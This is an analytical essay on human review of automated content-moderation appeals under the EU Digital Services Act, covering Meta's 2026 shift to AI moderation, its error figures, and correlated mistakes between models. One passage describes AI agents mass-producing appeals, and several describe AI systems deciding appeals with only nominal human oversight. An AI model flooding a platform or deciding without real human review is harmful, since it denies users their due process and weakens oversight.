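Complaints arrive unevenly. If a platform receives twice the usual number for one week and its staff have 10% spare capacity, they need ten weeks to clear the backlog. A post with a seven-day half-life will have lost almost all its value by then. A company that staffs for average volume will therefore be slowest during elections and wars, when speed matters most.

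A few difficult cases can also take up most of the reviewers' time. If nine complaints in ten take one minute each and the tenth takes twenty, the average is 2.9 minutes, and the tenth takes over two thirds of the total time. Complaints about closed accounts are often among the slow ones, because the reviewer may have to read a year of strikes.

Small languages are harder to staff than you would expect from the totals. A language with 0.1% of the 45.3 million complaints would have about 45,000, enough work for fewer than two people across all the platforms. Nobody would be available at night, and a second opinion would have to come from a rival company. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of European moderation data, found that automated decisions tended to be faster and more uniform across countries than manual ones, which more often applied to particular territories. The Digital Services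 Act doesn't require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate, so outsiders can't compare error rates in, say, Maltese and German.

Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That is an advantage over a team with no Maltese speaker. But Meta employees have said that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, so covering a language doesn't guarantee accurate judgments in it.

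Some of the work also harms the people who do it. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who says that human moderators suffer trauma from the worst material, but critics complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI takes over. Heer replies that Meta chose to build platforms of this size. This is fair, though it doesn't help a reviewer who has to watch a beheading today. The harm is probably easier to limit in appeals than in first decisions, since software can blur an image or describe it in words before a person decides whether to look. Shorter shifts would also help. If a tenth of complaints involve graphic material and the people reviewing them work half the usual hours, the workforce needed for two-minute reviews grows by only about 180 people.

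Bulk appeals are a more serious threat to the calculation. A person takes a few minutes to write an appeal, but an AI agent could write thousands overnight. At two minutes per complaint, ten times as many complaints would require nearly 18,000 reviewers. A platform can accept only one complaint per decision and group those from linked accounts, and European law lets it suspend people who keep filing unfounded ones. But it shouldn't reject an appeal just because AI wrote it, because a shopkeeper who writes poorly in the platform's language may use a chatbot and still have a good case. A better test is whether the appeal contains any fact about the particular decision.

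### What European law requires of a complaint decision

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave those decisions to software alone. The rule covers only complaints, so a platform may still use software alone for the first decision as long as it tells the user.

The more natural reading of the article is that software may sort complaints, find the relevant rule and draft a reply, while a person takes part in each decision. On this reading, a person also has to take part in restoring a post, because the article makes no exception for complaints that succeed. A company might argue that its staff supervise the complaint system if they watch its statistics and check a sample of results, but software alone would then decide every complaint outside the sample, which the second half of the rule forbids.

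The article doesn't specify how much the person has to do. A reviewer who accepts a draft every five seconds may satisfy the article's wording, but the user gets nothing that software couldn't have provided.

There is little public evidence about whether platforms comply. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that TikTok and X processed cases in suspiciously uniform times. It concluded that they probably automate many decisions without the labels the law requires. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company could also produce uniform times by sending out its staff's answers on a schedule. And failing to disclose that first decisions were automated would break a different rule from the one on complaints.

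Platforms' own reports don't settle whether review can keep up with automated volume. Trujillo and colleagues describe earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in one set of disclosures, but listed the corresponding decisions in the public database as not fully automated. If outsiders can't find out how platforms made their first decisions, they are even less likely to find out how platforms handled complaints.

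*Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament question, asks the European Commission how it reviews and enforces the ban on deciding complaints by automated means alone. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok may have fallen short on transparency and user protection. These findings are accusations that the companies can still answer.

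A regulator could use staffing records to estimate how long reviewers spend on each complaint. If a company decided 15.3 million complaints in half a year and had 300 people working on them for 850 hours each, those people spent at most one minute on the average complaint. With 30 people, the maximum would be six seconds, which no regulator should accept as human review. The regulator could also use the company's logs to check how often reviewers opened the disputed post and how often they changed the software's draft.

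### Meta's plan and its promise about appeals

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation companies. It said people would continue to play "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against closed accounts. A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), made the stronger promise that expert teams would make the final decision on those appeals. That would require them to see every such appeal, whereas people could play a key role by checking only a sample.

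Meta automated review faster than "the next few years" suggests. Wallace cites Financial Times reporting that large language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of 2026. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that the newspaper's sources thought the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this.

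Meta cut staff at the same time. In May it announced 8,000 job losses, including some on the teams that deal with harmful content, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. One employee told The Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation and that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their people. Another employee, quoted in Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), said that even users who know someone at Meta now find it very hard to reach a person who can help.

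Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who knew nobody at Meta, could reach only chatbots after she lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays a CBC News report that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her she could not appeal again. Meta did not tell her which rule her Facebook account had broken.

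With so many complaints and so few staff, it is unlikely that a person reviewed her appeal. The quick answer doesn't prove that no one did, because a reviewer might have been free and needed only two minutes. If software alone rejected the appeal, Meta broke its March promise but not European law, which doesn't protect a user in Canada. Camille Hanson, who lost her English-teaching accounts in Portugal, does have that protection, and her appeal took a week.

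In many of the more than 750 public comments that the Oversight Board received on closed accounts, other users said that no human seemed to have been involved, even in the appeal. Over 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review, though the group behind it has an interest in the subject because it also offers account-recovery services, as 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) points out. Another group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier rate, but some of the increase may come from more people hearing about the group and reporting their cases.

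According to Constantin, Meta replies that its newer AI makes fewer mistakes than people and that older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about. The second point is a good answer to the charge that the newer AI caused those bans, but it doesn't explain why the users' appeals failed. An owner who can't reach anyone has the same problem whichever tool closed the account.

### What Meta's error figures measure

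Meta says its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people in internal tests. This is a relative reduction, so it would lower an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, or a rate of 2% to about 1.7%. Meta's statements include neither people's error rate nor the number of cases tested, so readers can't tell how many mistakes using the AI would prevent.

Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. If the reviewers' decisions are treated as correct, any mistake the model shares with them counts as a success. Testing a model requires some standard like this, but outside experts could judge part of the sample.

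The average also hides differences between subjects. In an early test on sexual solicitation, Meta's AI found twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes results like that one, the AI must have done less well on other subjects, and it may have done worse than people on some. If satire is one of those, satirists would be worse off under AI review despite the average improvement.

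Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. This is a share of everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing, so it doesn't measure what share of Meta's removals were mistakes. With 200 billion pieces of content, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals in three months, though the true number may be far lower. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals during a very brief part of the quarter, an increase that wouldn't be visible in the 0.1% figure.

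### When an appeal repeats the first mistake

Even an accurate model can be bad at catching its own mistakes. Suppose 100 people appeal against wrongful removals. If a reviewer makes mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of the first model's mistakes, 10 posts stay down. If the company sends the appeals back to a model that repeats 70% of its errors, 70 stay down.

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it will review appeals of its own decisions. It may be right about 95% of all posts and still repeat most of its errors, because appeals bring back the posts it misjudged. If it classified a war reporter's footage as propaganda the first time, it will probably do so again. Running the model twice helps only when the first decision was a close call.

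Using a different model helps if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

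The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure the share of moderation mistakes a second model would repeat. Moderation is also mainly a choice between keeping and removing a post, and two models that both make the wrong choice always agree. Still, the finding shows that a company can't assume two models' mistakes are independent just because they come from different suppliers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, adds that AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

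Training can also link the two decisions, because two models may make the same mistakes if both learned from the same reviewers, even if the models come from different companies. According to heise, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions, and told staff to move from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

People can also share a machine's errors if they depend on it for their information. During Brazil's 2026 election campaign, a comment called the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), and Meta's automatic translation rendered the phrase as "future president", according to a complaint by his opponent's campaign. A reviewer who read only the translation, however carefully, would have mistaken the insult for praise, but a Portuguese speaker reading the original would have seen the error at once.

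New evidence is often the best way to keep an appeal from repeating the original mistake. A safety certificate, a login record showing that a hacker posted the material, or the full video instead of one frame gives the model different information to judge, even if the same model made the first decision. A user's explanation can also help, for example by pointing the model to the caption on the street attack clip.

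Explanations can also mislead a model, because anybody can write "this is satire". Suppose that reading explanations makes a model uphold 30 in 100 wrongful removals instead of 70, but also makes it restore 15 in 100 rightful removals instead of 5. The change is worthwhile if wrongful and rightful removals are equally common and the posts are harmless. If there are ten rightful removals for every wrongful one, the model restores 100 more bad posts for every 40 more good ones.

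A platform can measure how often a proposed AI reviewer would repeat the original mistakes. It can collect 1,000 removals that careful human reviewers have found to be wrong, give them to the AI reviewer as appeals, and count how many of the removals it upholds. The test should also include correct removals, because otherwise a model that restores everything would get a perfect score.

One compromise would let AI recommend restoring a post but never reject an appeal by itself. If 100 wrongful and 100 rightful removals were appealed, a model that repeated 70% of its errors and restored 5% of the rightful removals would settle 35 cases and leave 165 for people. If people missed one wrongful removal in ten, 7 wrongly removed posts would stay down, slightly fewer than the 10 if people reviewed every appeal. But this would save only about a sixth of their work, and in Europe a person would still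 have to confirm the 35 restorations.

### A better model or more appeals?

A company could argue that money spent on appeals would be better spent on preventing mistakes, and the arithmetic supports this more than critics of automation may like.

Suppose a model removes a million posts, 50,000 of them by mistake. If 10% of the wronged users appeal and reviewers correct nine in ten of those mistakes, 45,500 remain. A better model that makes 30,000 mistakes would leave fewer uncorrected even without appeals. For the first system to match that, 44% of the wronged users would have to appeal. Even a 13% improvement, the figure Meta gives, would cut the mistakes to 43,500, which is fewer than remain after these appeals.

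However, people are more likely to appeal against serious losses, so the 4,500 corrected mistakes may include many of the worst ones. If 500 of them are closed accounts, each as harmful as 100 lost posts, and the rest are single lost posts, the appeals prevent as much harm as correcting 54,000 lost posts. The better model would have to avoid many of those closures to do as well.

The argument also assumes that the company knows which model is better. Appeals are one way to find out, since they reveal facts that a test set may lack, such as a hacked account or a picture in the wrong matching bank. A company that stops listening to users will take longer to notice such problems. The choice is also partly false, because Meta expects its AI to take over repetitive work and could move some of the reviewers it no longer needs to appeals instead of dismissing them.

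### Where to spend scarce human time

Whatever its budget, a platform has to decide which cases its human reviewers see. A simple way to compare cases is to multiply the chance that the decision is wrong by the loss that a review could still prevent, then divide by the minutes the review takes. The table uses invented numbers and counts the loss of a minor post as 1.

| Case | Chance of a mistake | Preventable loss | Minutes | Value per minute |
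|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen account due for erasure | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Removed news video with a large audience | 10% | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Borderline joke seen by a few friends | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Removed post chosen at random | 5% | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |

If reviewers check the most irreversible decisions first, a decision to erase an account goes to the front of the queue even when the model is probably right about it. This order prevents the worst individual losses, but people spend many long reviews confirming correct decisions about fraudsters while a small mistake that affects a million posts waits. Someone also has to recognise an irreversible loss before it happens, which is easy when an account will be erased and harder when the decision concerns a post about today's protest.

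In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during its national day of action. Meta restored the account after about 90 minutes, but its administrators could not get in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that its security systems had wrongly reacted to an AI tool that was reading posts in bursts. The suspension covered the height of the event, even though 90 minutes would be an excellent result for most appeals. For an account like this, a person would have to review the decision before the suspension took effect, unless waiting would be dangerous.

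The Oversight Board wants platforms to prioritize human review of edge cases, which means selecting posts by the model's *uncertainty*. People then review the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong and where a human sense of context helps most, but this misses the mistakes the model makes confidently. The cartoon of the Colombian police matched a stored fingerprint, so a system that sent only doubtful cases to people would have kept removing it. Many borderline posts, like the joke in the table, also matter little to anyone.

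Choosing cases by *reach* protects large audiences, and review can be fast when a company has a reason to hurry. After Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the presidential candidates equally, Meta said its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on their campaigns' advertising accounts. The company can evidently provide quick human review for a few important users, but choosing by reach puts everyone else at a disadvantage. A teacher with 200 followers may depend on her account more than a celebrity does, and a company that always starts with the largest accounts may never get to hers.

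*Random choice* is the only method that gives every kind of mistake a chance of being noticed, including confident mistakes about obscure people who never appeal. It would also let a company measure the chance of a mistake in each row of the table. It looks wasteful in the table because, at a 5% error rate, about 95 out of 100 reviews will find nothing wrong.

Random review need not take much time away from other cases. Six hundred reviewers work about 510,000 hours in half a year. One per cent of that time is enough for 153,000 random checks at two minutes each, or about 1,000 checks for each of 150 combinations of language and rule.
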